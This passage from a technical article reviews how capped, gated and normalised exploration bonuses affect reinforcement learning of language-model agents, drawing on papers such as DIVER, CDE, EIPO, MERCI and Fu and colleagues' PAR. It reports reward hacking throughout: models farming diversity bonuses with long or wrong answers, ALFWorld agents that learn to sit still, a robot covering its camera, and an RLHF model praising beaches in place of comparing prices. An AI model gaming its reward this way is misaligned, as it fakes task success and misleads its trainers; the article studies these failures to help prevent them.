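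Size does matter if success depends partly on chance. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while another succeeds 70% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.5 with each success. Their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the agent learns the less reliable policy. A limit on *b* contains the loss. Let *p*\* be the highest success rate any policy can reach, and suppose *b* never exceeds *c*. The most reliable policy earns at least *p*\* on average, and a policy with success rate *p* earns at most *p*(1 + *c*). The policy with the highest gated reward therefore satisfies

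$$p \geq \frac{p^*}{1+c}.$$

With *c* = 0.15, a gated agent succeeds at least 87% as often as the most reliable policy. Without a gate, the same limit guarantees much less on hard questions. If the best policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, an ungated bonus of 0.15 is worth more than the expected reward for answering, which is 0.1. A gated agent would still have to succeed at least 8.7% of the time.

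### Extra searches, multiplied by accuracy

*LexiHorizon* gates its capped bonus for tool calls in this way. Its agent uses a search engine that is sensitive to wording, so a sensible query may find nothing until the agent tries another name or alias. A second language model grades the final answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9*y*. For an attempt with *N* tool calls, the bonus is

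$$\min(0.005N,\ 0.15) \times 0.9y.$$

Thirty calls raise the reward for a fully correct answer from 0.9 to 1.035, and for a mostly correct one from 0.675 to 0.776. Before deductions of up to 0.4 for formatting errors and up to 0.5 for repeated content, a better grade always raises the reward more than any number of calls can.

The agent started from Qwen3.5-9B. On three tests of web research, training raised its accuracy from 51.1% to 59.8% (XBench), from 32.0% to 35.9% (WebWalkerQA) and from 36.4% to 38.5% (BrowseComp-ZH). However, no experiment trained the agent without the bonus, so it isn't clear that the bonus contributed anything. The experiments varied how much text the model could hold and whether the program removed old search results from that text. When the old results stayed in, the agent trained with the same gated bonus scored 49.6%, 30.0% and 31.6%, all below the starting model.

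The bonus also seems unlikely to explain why the agent searched so much. In testing, the full agent averaged 54.9 tool calls per question, compared with 29.5 for the agent that kept its old results. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it gave the full agent no direct incentive to make the other 25. Clearing old results seems to have made long searches more useful, and the reward for accuracy alone may have been enough to encourage them.

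### Unusual but correct solutions

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for the gate itself. Its method, DIVER, rewards a language model for solving mathematics problems in different ways. Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates several attempts at each question, eight in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

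DIVER measures how much each attempt differs from the other seven. One measure is based on the overlap in short sequences of words, and the other is the share of an attempt's formulas that appear in no other attempt. If an attempt contains ten formulas and four are unique to it, it scores 0.4. With *r* = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *d* for the diversity score, the reward is

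$$r' = r + \lambda \cdot \min(d, \sigma) \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues set σ to 0.65 and λ to 0.1, and lower λ during training. The bonus therefore never exceeds 0.065.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the method that combines both measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for the same algorithm without the bonus. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. The mathematics gains on four other models were also modest, between 1.3 and 1.7 points.

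Hu and colleagues then changed which attempts could earn the bonus:

| Attempts that earn the diversity bonus | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct ones only | Stable length, best accuracy |
| All | Responses grew much longer, accuracy fell sharply |
| Wrong ones only | Responses grew much longer, accuracy fell sharply |
| All, with a penalty for length | Length under control, accuracy still poor |

The model had learned to earn higher diversity scores by writing longer responses. A length penalty stopped this but didn't restore accuracy, so length was only part of the problem. If these runs kept the limit of 0.065, capping the bonus far below the task reward wasn't enough to protect training either. GRPO rescales reward differences within each group, so when all eight answers are wrong, even a tiny bonus can determine which ones are reinforced. With the gate in place, by contrast, varying λ made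 little difference, and even fairly large values reduced accuracy only slightly.

The ablation also undercuts Hu and colleagues' claim that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged because it is potential-based, with the diversity of the text so far as the potential. The potential doesn't return to zero when the response ends, so a term is left over, as in Grześ's example with two goals. Here that term is the diversity score of the finished response. Because the model can influence this score, the protection against farming comes from the gate rather than from the potential-based form. Setting the final potential to zero would make the claim true but leave GRPO with nothing to learn from the bonus.

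One result suggests that the gate also changes what kind of diversity the model learns. When Hu and colleagues measured 1,560 responses, those from the DIVER model were less diverse than those from the model trained without the bonus (0.70 against 0.81 for wording and 0.48 against 0.58 for formulas), but more often correct. A model can easily produce varied text by being wrong in many ways, and the gate withholds the bonus from wrong answers.

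### A limit that depends on the task reward

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use a formula that looks like a gate but may not be one. CDE stands for curiosity-driven exploration. Its bonus *B* is the average of −log *p* over the words and word pieces in a response, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each one before choosing it. A response that the model itself found unlikely earns more. The reward is

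$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right),$$

where ω is a weight that changes during training, α scales the bonus, and κ limits it to a fraction of the task reward. Dai and colleagues use κ = 3 and α = 1. At these settings, the bonus reaches its limit for a correct answer when the typical probability (the geometric mean) falls to about 72%.

What a wrong answer can earn depends on how the designer scores it. With ω = 1:

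| Task reward *r* | Largest bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 to 1.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.33 | −1 to −0.67 |

If wrong answers score 0, the formula gives a bonus only to correct answers. If they score −1, as Dai and colleagues assume in their proof, a wrong answer can earn as large a bonus as a correct one. The bonus can't make a wrong answer's total positive, and the highest-scoring wrong answer still scores 1.67 below the lowest-scoring correct one. But among wrong answers, the model earns more for the less likely ones.

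Dai and colleagues want this effect. A confident mistake has a low *B*, so it gets nearly the full penalty of −1, while an unusual mistake gets a milder one. They report that under ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, but with the bonus it remained more confident in its right answers throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Without the bonus, the average score was 48.2%. It was the same with a constant bonus weight, 48.7% with a weight that declined linearly, and 49.7% with one that followed a more gradual curve. The best result, 50.6%, came from a weight that stayed high early in training and then dropped abruptly to zero. Limiting the bonus to a third of the task reward was therefore not enough to make it useful, and the bonus helped only when its weight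 also fell to zero. Dai and colleagues didn't test other values of κ, so their results don't show how much the limit itself mattered.

Rewarding wrong answers damaged DIVER but not CDE. The abrupt end of the bonus may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that CDE averages over the response, so a model can't earn more just by writing more.

### Other conditions for the bonus

A designer can also set conditions other than a correct final answer. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) train agents to work on software over many turns. Because rewards for individual steps can lead such agents away from the long-term goal, they use *gated reward accumulation*, which counts step rewards only if a higher-level reward reaches a set threshold. A threshold is more flexible than a requirement to succeed. For example,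 if the higher-level reward were the share of tests a program passes, the designer could set the threshold at half, so that an agent would keep its step rewards for a partly working program. The designer would then have to ensure that the agent couldn't earn more by stopping at half than by finishing the task.

*Search-G1* (2026) adds a condition about whether the search was necessary. Its bonus for a correct answer found by searching depends on the product of two scores. One measures how much the answer depends on the evidence retrieved, and the other is high when the model can't answer well without searching. If either is near zero, so is the bonus. A model that already knows the capital of France therefore gains almost nothing by looking it up. The constants are set so that correct answers always earn more than wrong ones, which always earn more than answers in an invalid format.

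*Search2Skill* (2026) compares groups of attempts. The model answers the same question several times, sometimes after exploring and sometimes directly. Exploring attempts earn a bonus for quality only if their average accuracy is more than 0.25 above that of the direct attempts. If three of four exploring attempts succeed and one of four direct attempts does, the difference is 0.5 and the exploring attempts earn the bonus. If only two of the four exploring attempts succeed, the difference is exactly 0.25 and they don't. If the direct attempts are ahead by more than 0.25, they earn a bonus of 1 instead.

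This comparison addresses an objection to simpler gates, which reward exploration that accompanied a success even if it contributed nothing. But the condition applies to the whole group, so under this formula an exploring attempt can share in the bonus even if its own answer was wrong. If the model stops trying one of the two strategies, there is nothing to compare and the bonus falls to zero.

### Needlessly long successes

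A gate still lets the agent collect bonuses on the way to a success, as the robot did when it spent 70 steps collecting them at the doorway. Under LexiHorizon's formula, an agent that finds the answer with its first search can raise its reward by almost 15% by making 29 more calls. The limit of 30 calls caps this waste, and the penalty for repetition discourages the agent from simply repeating calls, but the formula still rewards calls the agent doesn't need.

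*SAAS* (2026) replaces the bonus with a deduction. On questions that require searching, the program finds the smallest number of searches, $N_{\min}$, among the model's correct attempts. A fully correct attempt with *N* searches then loses

$$\alpha \max(0,\ N - N_{\min}).$$

If the correct attempts used two, three and six searches, they lose 0, α and 4α respectively. The model can make as many searches as the question seems to need, but gains nothing from unnecessary searches. On questions it can answer without searching, every search lowers its reward by α.

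Making a deduction only when the answer is correct can leave a correct answer with a lower reward than a partly correct one, a problem that doesn't arise when a bonus depends on correctness. *SAAS* scores accuracy from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the correct one, and deducts for surplus searches only when the answer is fully correct. If α were 0.05, a perfect answer with six surplus searches would earn 0.7, while an answer with an overlap of 0.8 would avoid the deduction and earn more. The deduction therefore effectively needs a cap that keeps it small compared with the gap between a perfect answer and a nearly perfect one.

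*Search-G1* avoids this by subtracting the same fixed penalty from the reward for any correct attempt that uses two or more searches. The penalty is small enough that every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one. But the program allows up to four searches, so an agent that has made two can make two more without further penalty.

Some designers penalize long attempts instead of using a bonus or a gate. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, then subtracts a penalty that grows steadily from 0 at a threshold length to 1 at the maximum length. If the threshold were 40 steps and the maximum 80, a success at step 60 would earn 0.5, and a success at step 80 would earn 0, the same as a quick failure. The penalty therefore discourages wasted steps but may also discourage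 persistence.

### Before the first success

The main objection to a gate is that the agent gets no help until it succeeds, even though it needs help most before then. In the 50-step corridor, a robot moving at random almost never reaches the door, so a gated bonus for moving forward would nearly always be zero.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests novelty bonuses that an agent keeps even when it fails, so its results show how much help an agent might lose if the bonus depended on success. In a task called MysteryPath, agents never sustained success without a bonus and did so reliably with one. In MemoryS13, where the agent has to remember an object it saw earlier, one type of neural network needed 12.6 million steps to sustain success without a bonus and 0.7 million with one. In a third task, the bonus made no difference.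 Early help therefore isn't always necessary, but in some tasks the agent doesn't learn without it.

Language models can often do some of the task before training starts. The model in *LexiHorizon* answered between 32% and 51% of the benchmark questions correctly before its search training. That training used 16 attempts per question, which gives a model that succeeds 5% of the time a 56% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%. On questions that hard, all 16 attempts usually fail and earn the same reward, so GRPO can't use them to improve the model. The software-engineering agents had ten attempts at each problem, and their training program discarded any problem on which all ten earned the same reward.

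In response, designers have given some credit for failed attempts. *SIGHT* (2026), which trains a search agent, rewards an answer for its overlap with the correct one. If the overlap is zero, the agent can still earn a reward for finding useful evidence, so it has something to learn from when it retrieves the right document but misreads it. The evidence reward must be small, though, or the agent could earn more from finding evidence than from a partly correct answer. An answer with an overlap of 0.1 earns 0.1, so if finding evidence earned 0.3, the agent would do better to find the evidence and then give an answer with no overlap.

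*LexiHorizon* increases the bonus gradually with the answer's grade, so an answer graded 0.25 earns a quarter of the accuracy reward and a proportionate bonus. Sun and colleagues' threshold can serve the same purpose. CDE scores wrong answers at −1, so even they can earn a bonus, and it can distinguish between mistakes when every attempt fails.

Hu and colleagues would defend withholding the bonus from failed attempts by pointing out that, on hard problems, the diversity bonus is much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. A model therefore has the most to gain from collecting the bonus without solving the problem on exactly the problems where it most needs help. Their ablation supports the gate for models that already solve some of their training problems. It doesn't bear on an agent that solves none, because that agent would never receive a bonus restricted to correct answers.

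### Comparing the explorer with an agent that gets no bonus

Extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) makes the bonus depend on success without waiting for a success in each episode. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for video games, before gated bonuses became common in training language models. EIPO trains two policies side by side. One learns from the task reward alone, and the other from the task reward plus an exploration bonus. The second has to do as well at the task as the first.

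Let $J_E(\pi)$ be the expected task return of a policy π, and $J_{E+I}(\pi)$ its expected return with bonuses included. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{E+I}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_E(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_E(\pi').$$

If the agent met this condition exactly, its policy would be one of the best for the original task, and the bonuses could only decide between policies that were equally good. No designer knows the best possible task return in advance, however. Chen and colleagues therefore use the current task-only policy, $\pi_E$, as a stand-in for the best one and turn the condition into a penalty with a multiplier α, which can't be negative:

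$$\min_{\alpha \geq 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big[J_{E+I}(\pi) + \alpha\big(J_E(\pi) - J_E(\pi_E)\big)\Big].$$

The task reward appears in both parts, so the exploring policy in effect trains on $(1+\alpha)R + B$. At α = 0, a bonus of 1 counts as much as a task reward of 1. At α = 4, it counts for a fifth as much. The program updates the multiplier by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\big(J_E(\pi) - J_E(\pi_E)\big),$$

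where β is a step size. If exploring makes the agent worse at the task, the difference is negative, α rises, and the bonus loses influence. If the explorer does better, α falls and the bonus gains influence.

Before the first success, neither policy has earned any task reward, so the difference between their task rewards is zero. α therefore stays the same and the explorer keeps earning bonuses, whereas a multiplicative gate would give it none. The explorer is held to a higher standard only as the task-only policy improves.

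Running two separate agents would double the experience needed. Chen and colleagues instead alternate between the two policies, using the episodes that one generates to improve the other, and switch when progress stalls. Sharing episodes works only while the policies remain similar, so the program limits how far each can move from the other in an update.

The first test of EIPO used a small map with a task reward at the top and objects along a corridor at the bottom. The objects moved to new places in every episode, so they kept producing novelty bonuses from RND. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards stayed with the objects and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell during the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the task reward, and rose after about a million steps, when there was more to gain from the task than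 from exploring.

The main test covered 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per game and method. Chen and colleagues estimated how likely a run of one method was to outscore a run of another:

| Comparison | Probability that the first method scores higher |
|---|---|
| PPO with an RND bonus against PPO alone | 0.49 |
| EIPO against PPO alone | 0.65 |
| EIPO against an RND bonus that declines on a schedule | 0.59 |

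Across the full set of games, an ordinary RND bonus was as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO's advantage over PPO alone is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67. Its multiplier also changed differently from game to game. It usually rose during training, which resembles a declining bonus, but in Carnival it fell near the end, just as the agent's score jumped, which a schedule fixed in advance couldn't have provided for.

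To check whether EIPO gained on easy games by losing the bonus's benefit on hard ones, Chen and colleagues looked separately at the games where RND beat PPO alone. Relative to PPO, EIPO's mean score was 436 and plain RND's was 385, but both confidence intervals run from about 100 to over 750, so the data show only that EIPO kept most of the benefit. Another method, which kept two policies similar without requiring the explorer to match the other at the task, scored 1.5, so similarity between the policies can't by itself account for EIPO's results.

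With EIPO, the designer doesn't have to choose a fixed weight for each task. In a smaller set of games, it did better than RND with a weight tuned for each game. The designer still has to set a starting value for α and a step size. Chen and colleagues kept the same values when they replaced RND with a bonus for prediction errors, and the gains became less consistent. They couldn't tell whether the new bonus was worse or the settings needed retuning.

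## When a capped bonus can still be exploited

If four conditions hold, a cap below the task reward ensures that the best policy finishes the task. The agent must be able to finish reliably, and the training algorithm must give small rewards little influence. The program that awards the bonus must recognise exploration correctly, and the task reward must measure what the designer wants. Any of these conditions can fail even with a well-chosen cap, and some of these failures also affect bonuses that cancel, run out or depend on success.

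### When the agent may fail at the task

The cap inequality compared the bonuses with the reward for a task the agent is certain to finish. If an attempt succeeds only with probability *p*, and γ = 1, the attempt is worth *pR* on average. Trying the task then earns more than farming only if

$$B_{\text{farm}} - B_{\text{try}} < pR,$$

where $B_{\text{try}}$ is the average bonus the agent collects in an episode in which it attempts the task.

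In the five-room house, the robot earns 0.5 in total for visiting the rooms and 1 for completing the task. Suppose it succeeds in 30% of its attempts at the task. If it has time for either the rooms or the task but not both, it earns 0.5 by visiting the rooms and 0.3 on average by attempting the task, so it farms the bonuses. If it has time to visit the rooms first and then attempt the task, it earns 0.8 on average by doing both, so the bonuses don't discourage it from attempting the task.

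During training, *p* is the agent's current success rate, which may be far below what it could reach with practice. A robot that could learn to succeed 90% of the time still earns more by touring while its success rate is below 50%. Touring gives it no practice at the task, so its success rate may never get that high.

Costs can make this worse. Let *D* be the bonus the agent forgoes by trying, *K* the extra step costs of an attempt, and *L* a penalty for an attempt that fails. Trying earns more if

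$$pR - (1-p)L - K > D, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{D + K + L}{R + L}.$$

The table shows the success rate the robot needs before trying is worthwhile, with *R* = 1 and 0.5 in bonuses.

| Costs of trying | Must choose between rooms and task | Can tour first, then try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Any above 0 |
| 0.1 in extra steps | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 for a failed attempt | 67% | 33% |
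| Both | 73% | 40% |

With the penalty of 0.5, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time won't attempt the task even after it has collected every bonus, because an attempt loses 0.05 on average. The robot would also avoid the task if there were no bonus, so the bonus isn't the cause.

The designer can make the penalty favour the task by applying it to every episode that ends without success, including those in which the robot never tried. Without step costs, the required success rate is then *D*/(*R* + *L*). A penalty of 1 lowers it to 25%, so the robot with a 30% success rate tries the task, because it loses 0.4 on average by trying and 0.5 by touring. Step costs also favour the task if they apply whatever the robot does and stop only when it finishes the task.

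An agent that always attempts the task may still sacrifice some reliability for bonuses. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if it goes straight to the task, but only 60% of the time if it tours the rooms first, because it has less time left. Going straight there earns 0.9 on average, and touring first earns 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The best policy with bonuses therefore fails four times as often as it needs to. More generally, if bonuses are never negative and total at most *C*, the policy with the highest return has a success rate of

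$$p \geq p^* - \frac{C}{R},$$

where *p*\* is the highest success rate any policy can reach. A cap of 0.5 could cost up to 50 percentage points of reliability, and a cap of 0.05 could cost up to 5. Where failures are expensive, this is a better guide to the size of the cap than the comparison with *R*.

Bonuses that fully cancel don't have this problem, because Ng and colleagues' proof covers tasks with random outcomes. ELLA's proof covers only tasks where the same actions always lead to the same result. Bonuses that run out can distort the agent's choice only while they last. A gated bonus gives the agent no reason to avoid the task, though it can still favour a less reliable policy.

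### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

A cap limits rewards, but some algorithms rescale rewards before they use them. GRPO, which reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average, gives each of the *n* attempts in a group the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_n)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Because of the division, any group whose rewards differ at all has about the same total influence, however small the differences are.

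Suppose four attempts all fail, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.05. The mean reward is 0.025 and each reward lies 0.025 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.025 and the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Two real successes in a group of four produce exactly the same numbers:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.05, 0.05 (all fail, two earn a bonus) | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0.0005, 0.0005 (the same, with a bonus 100 times smaller) | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
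| 0, 0, 1, 1 (two succeed, no bonus) | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0.05, 1 (one succeeds, another earns a bonus) | −0.62, −0.62, −0.50, 1.73 |

In the last row, the bonus has little effect because a real success accounts for most of the spread in rewards. The agent can exploit the bonus in groups where every attempt fails, which are most common early in training and on the hardest tasks.

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same effect for a gated bonus. Their model answers each question eight times without access to the correct answer. Attempts that agree with the most common answer earn 1, and the others earn −1. Those in the majority also gain or lose up to 0.05 depending on a score for their reasoning, so they always earn at least 0.95. If all the attempts agree, the advantage is

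$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{b_i - \bar{b}}{s_b + \epsilon/\lambda},$$

where $b_i$ is the bonus before weighting, $\bar{b}$ and $s_b$ are its mean and standard deviation in the group, λ is the weight of 0.1, and ε is a constant of 0.000001 that prevents division by zero. The weight multiplies both the differences between the rewards and their spread, so the division almost cancels it. If $s_b$ were 0.2, the designer would have to reduce λ from 0.1 to 0.000005 just to halve the advantages.

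A gate therefore moves the problem from groups where every attempt fails to groups where every attempt passes the gate. This is usually less harmful, because the algorithm is choosing among successes. Gwak and Ritter's best bonus raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 percentage points over the same training without it. But agreement was only a stand-in for correctness, so a group that agreed on a wrong answer would have had as much influence as one that agreed on a correct answer.

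### An agent that learned to sit still

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, describes a much worse outcome. Language-model agents of three sizes learned household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, with a task reward of 10. At each step they also predicted features of their next observation, such as their location, and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy. These bonuses telescope, so their total over an episode can't exceed 0.1, a hundredth of the task reward.

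Agents of all three sizes stopped completing tasks. The success rate reached zero after 30 training steps for the smallest model, 85 for the middle one and 65 for the largest. By the end, the agents made perfect predictions and used all 50 steps of every episode. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, the question of why an agent that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay somewhere completely predictable.

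Reducing the weight on the bonus to a tenth made no difference. Several other changes did, as these results for the middle-sized model show:

| Training | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 49.5% |
| Bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
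| Bonus, withdrawn early in training | 40.1% |
| Random payments with the same spread as the bonus | 23.4% |

Most of these results come from single runs, so the differences of one to three points mean little. The collapse is hardly in doubt, because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the division. The runs with random rewards suggest that amplification does damage on its own, by adding noise that obscures the task reward. But agents can't learn to collect random rewards, and those runs never collapsed to zero.

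Two of the standard protections failed in Wang's program. The bonuses cancelled over an episode, but the program treated each step as a separate sample and normalised the bonuses step by step, so the algorithm never used their total. With up to 200 steps in a pool, normalisation could also produce advantages much larger than ±1, and Wang measured values of 5 to 9 in either direction. Ng and colleagues' theorem didn't apply in any case, because the potential depended on the agent's own predictions. If every failed attempt earned the same total and the algorithm normalised those totals, there would be no differences between failed attempts for it to amplify.

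Phasing out the bonus worked only if it ended early enough. With a slower schedule, the agent began to decline while the bonus weight was still about 0.068, and it didn't recover once the weight reached zero. Removing the division 70 steps after a collapse didn't help either, because by then the agent no longer earned any task reward to learn from.

Some small rewards are harmless even when GRPO amplifies them. The same program deducted 0.1 for invalid actions, and agents trained with that penalty and no bonus remained healthy. Avoiding invalid actions is compatible with finishing a household task, but making the next observation easy to predict often isn't.

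### Limiting influence instead of reward

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The four failed attempts then have advantages of −0.025 and 0.025, compared with −0.5 and 0.5 in the group with two successes. A bonus one-twentieth the size of the task reward therefore has one-twentieth of the task reward's influence.

*TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.4, the failed attempts with a bonus have advantages of about 0.06 and the successes in the other group 1.25, which preserves the ratio. But if nearly every attempt in the batch fails, the batch's standard deviation is tiny too, and the bonus has a large effect again. The same could happen in PPO implementations that normalise advantages over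 a batch.

Leaving out groups in which every attempt fails is a less complete fix, as Wang's result of 39.6% suggests. Such groups may not exist if the task has a graded score. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that gives partial credit, Wang found that the prediction bonus still did serious harm, because task scores within a group were often so close that differences in the bonus outweighed differences in the score.

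The size of the group also matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a lead of 0.05 counts as much as a lead of 1. But if both attempts earn the same bonus for differing from each other, the bonus cancels. In larger groups, the effect of normalisation varies irregularly with group size. For one size, it reduced the calculated probability that a model trained with a diversity bonus gives the best answer from 0.875 to 0.686, while for another the probability barely changed.

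MERCI, the method introduced in *Count Counts*, normalises the bonus separately from the task reward. Let *A* be the usual GRPO advantage based on correct and incorrect answers, and *B* the novelty bonus. MERCI first calculates

$$E = \max\left(0,\ \frac{B - \text{mean}(B)}{\text{std}(B)}\right),$$

so only attempts with above-average novelty earn anything. It then combines the two:

$$A' = \begin{cases}\min\big(A + \eta E,\ (1+\alpha)A\big) & \text{if } A \geq 0\\ \min\big(A + \eta E,\ (1-\alpha)A\big) & \text{if } A < 0\end{cases}$$

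In the mathematics experiments, the weight η was at most 0.4 with GRPO, and α was 0.5. Suppose η is 0.4 and an unusual attempt has *E* = 2, so its bonus is 0.8 before the limit applies. If the attempt is correct and *A* is 1, the sum of 1.8 exceeds the limit, so the advantage becomes 1.5. If it is wrong and *A* is −1, the sum of −0.2 also exceeds the limit, so the advantage becomes −0.5. The bonus can therefore halve the penalty for a wrong answer but can't make its advantage positive.

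If every attempt fails, *A* is 0 for all of them and the limit is also 0, so novelty has no effect. This prevents the exploit in the group of four failures, but, as with a gate, the bonus doesn't help the agent until it succeeds.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MERCI raised average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding uncertainty to each token's advantage, instead of using one normalised bonus for the whole response, reduced accuracy to 39.3%, below ordinary GRPO. This supports MERCI's way of calculating the bonus, but the ablations didn't vary η or α or remove the limit, so they don't show how much protection the limit provides.

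*DPEPO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scales advantages instead of adding a bonus. It calculates advantages from success alone, then multiplies each step's advantage by a factor between 0 and 2 that depends on how varied the agent's actions are. This encourages varied steps more in successful attempts and discourages them less in failed ones. Because the factor is never negative, variety can't turn a failed attempt's negative advantage into a positive one. If every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the factor has no effect.

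With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method completed 98.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.5% for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also let the agent act in four copies of the environment at once and first trained it on example solutions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the multiplier contributed.

### When the program misjudges exploration

If a designer lists five rooms that earn 0.1 each, the total bonus is capped at 0.5 only if the program recognises each room correctly. Suppose a camera-based classifier mistakes a room with the lights off for a different room. The robot can then earn ten bonuses by visiting every room with the lights on and then off, for a total of 1, which equals the reward for the task. If the classifier also confuses rooms seen from unusual angles, the total could be far higher.

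A running total prevents this because the program stops giving bonuses once they add up to 0.5, whatever the classifier has counted. ELLA's limit of one bonus per instruction gives similar protection. When the detector is a learned model, limiting the bonuses directly is therefore safer than estimating their total from the number of behaviours the model should recognise.

A direct limit restricts how much the agent can earn from mistakes, but even a small bonus for the wrong behaviour can do harm. The neural network that estimated novelty for MERCI gave high scores to Python code, although the model couldn't run code and didn't need it for the problems. The method therefore removed bonuses for code, meaningless repetition and rare characters. Without this filter, average accuracy fell to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of ordinary GRPO, even though the bonus's influence was still limited. *Count Counts*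 lists only one result for each version, so chance may account for some of the gap.

Testing the detector on ordinary behaviour may not show how often it will make mistakes in training. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a robot that behaves normally for 100 steps would trigger about one false bonus. But if one corner of the hall triggers most of those false alarms, the robot will learn to go there. The designer needs to repeat the test on the trained agent's behaviour, especially on episodes with high bonuses and no task reward.

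Detector errors matter less if the bonuses cancel out. If the detector mislabels a cupboard as a new room, the potential gives the robot a poor hint but doesn't change the best policy. If bonuses run out, the robot can collect false ones only until it reaches the limit on the total or the schedule ends. If a gate withholds bonuses unless the robot completes the task, false bonuses can add pointless steps to a successful attempt but can't make a failed one worthwhile.

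Accurate detection isn't enough, though. Wang's program used fixed rules to check predictions against what the agent observed. The agents that sat still earned their bonuses for correct predictions, but those predictions were no longer a sign of useful exploration.

### When the task reward is wrong

A cap on exploration bonuses makes the task reward outweigh them, which is a disadvantage if the task reward is faulty. Suppose the robot's task is to clean the house, and it earns 1 when its camera detects no dirt. It can earn that 1 by covering the camera but at most 0.5 by touring the rooms, so it does best by covering the camera. Lowering the cap would only widen the gap between the two rewards.

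Cancelling exploration bonuses or letting them run out doesn't fix a faulty task goal. Releasing a bonus only after the agent succeeds doesn't help either if covering the camera counts as success. In CoastRunners, the boat earned its points from the game's own scoring rule, so limiting any additional bonus would not have stopped it from circling in the lagoon.

Limiting the main reward can help in some cases. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list "reward capping" among possible defences against reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argue that it can prevent strategies with a low probability of an extremely high payoff. If a software fault gives a reward of 10,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, exploiting it earns 10 per attempt on average, ten times the reward of 1 for completing the task. Capping the reward at 1 reduces that average to 0.001.

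"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a cap wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. The robot would get the normal reward for a clean house without cleaning, so a cap on abnormally large rewards wouldn't affect it. The paper adds that choosing the right limit could be subtle, because the designer may have to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each time step.

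*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested limits on the main reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer, and a language model then trains on its scores. The language model can learn to write responses that score highly but aren't good. When asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, a model trained this way praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length instead.

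The first experiments trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Some runs capped the reward model's score, so that with a cap of 5.0, for example, any higher score became 5.0. Lower caps reduced the scores Gemma reached but improved its *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a separate language model preferred Gemma's responses to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

Fu and colleagues then compared several ways to transform the score. Their own method, PAR, subtracts the score of a reference response generated by the earlier model, then applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, to the difference. A response that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88 and one that scores 5 points above it earns 0.993, so raising the score further adds little reward. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of prompts, adjusted for response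 length. A win rate of 50% means no change from the earlier model.

| Main reward | Win rate after training |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

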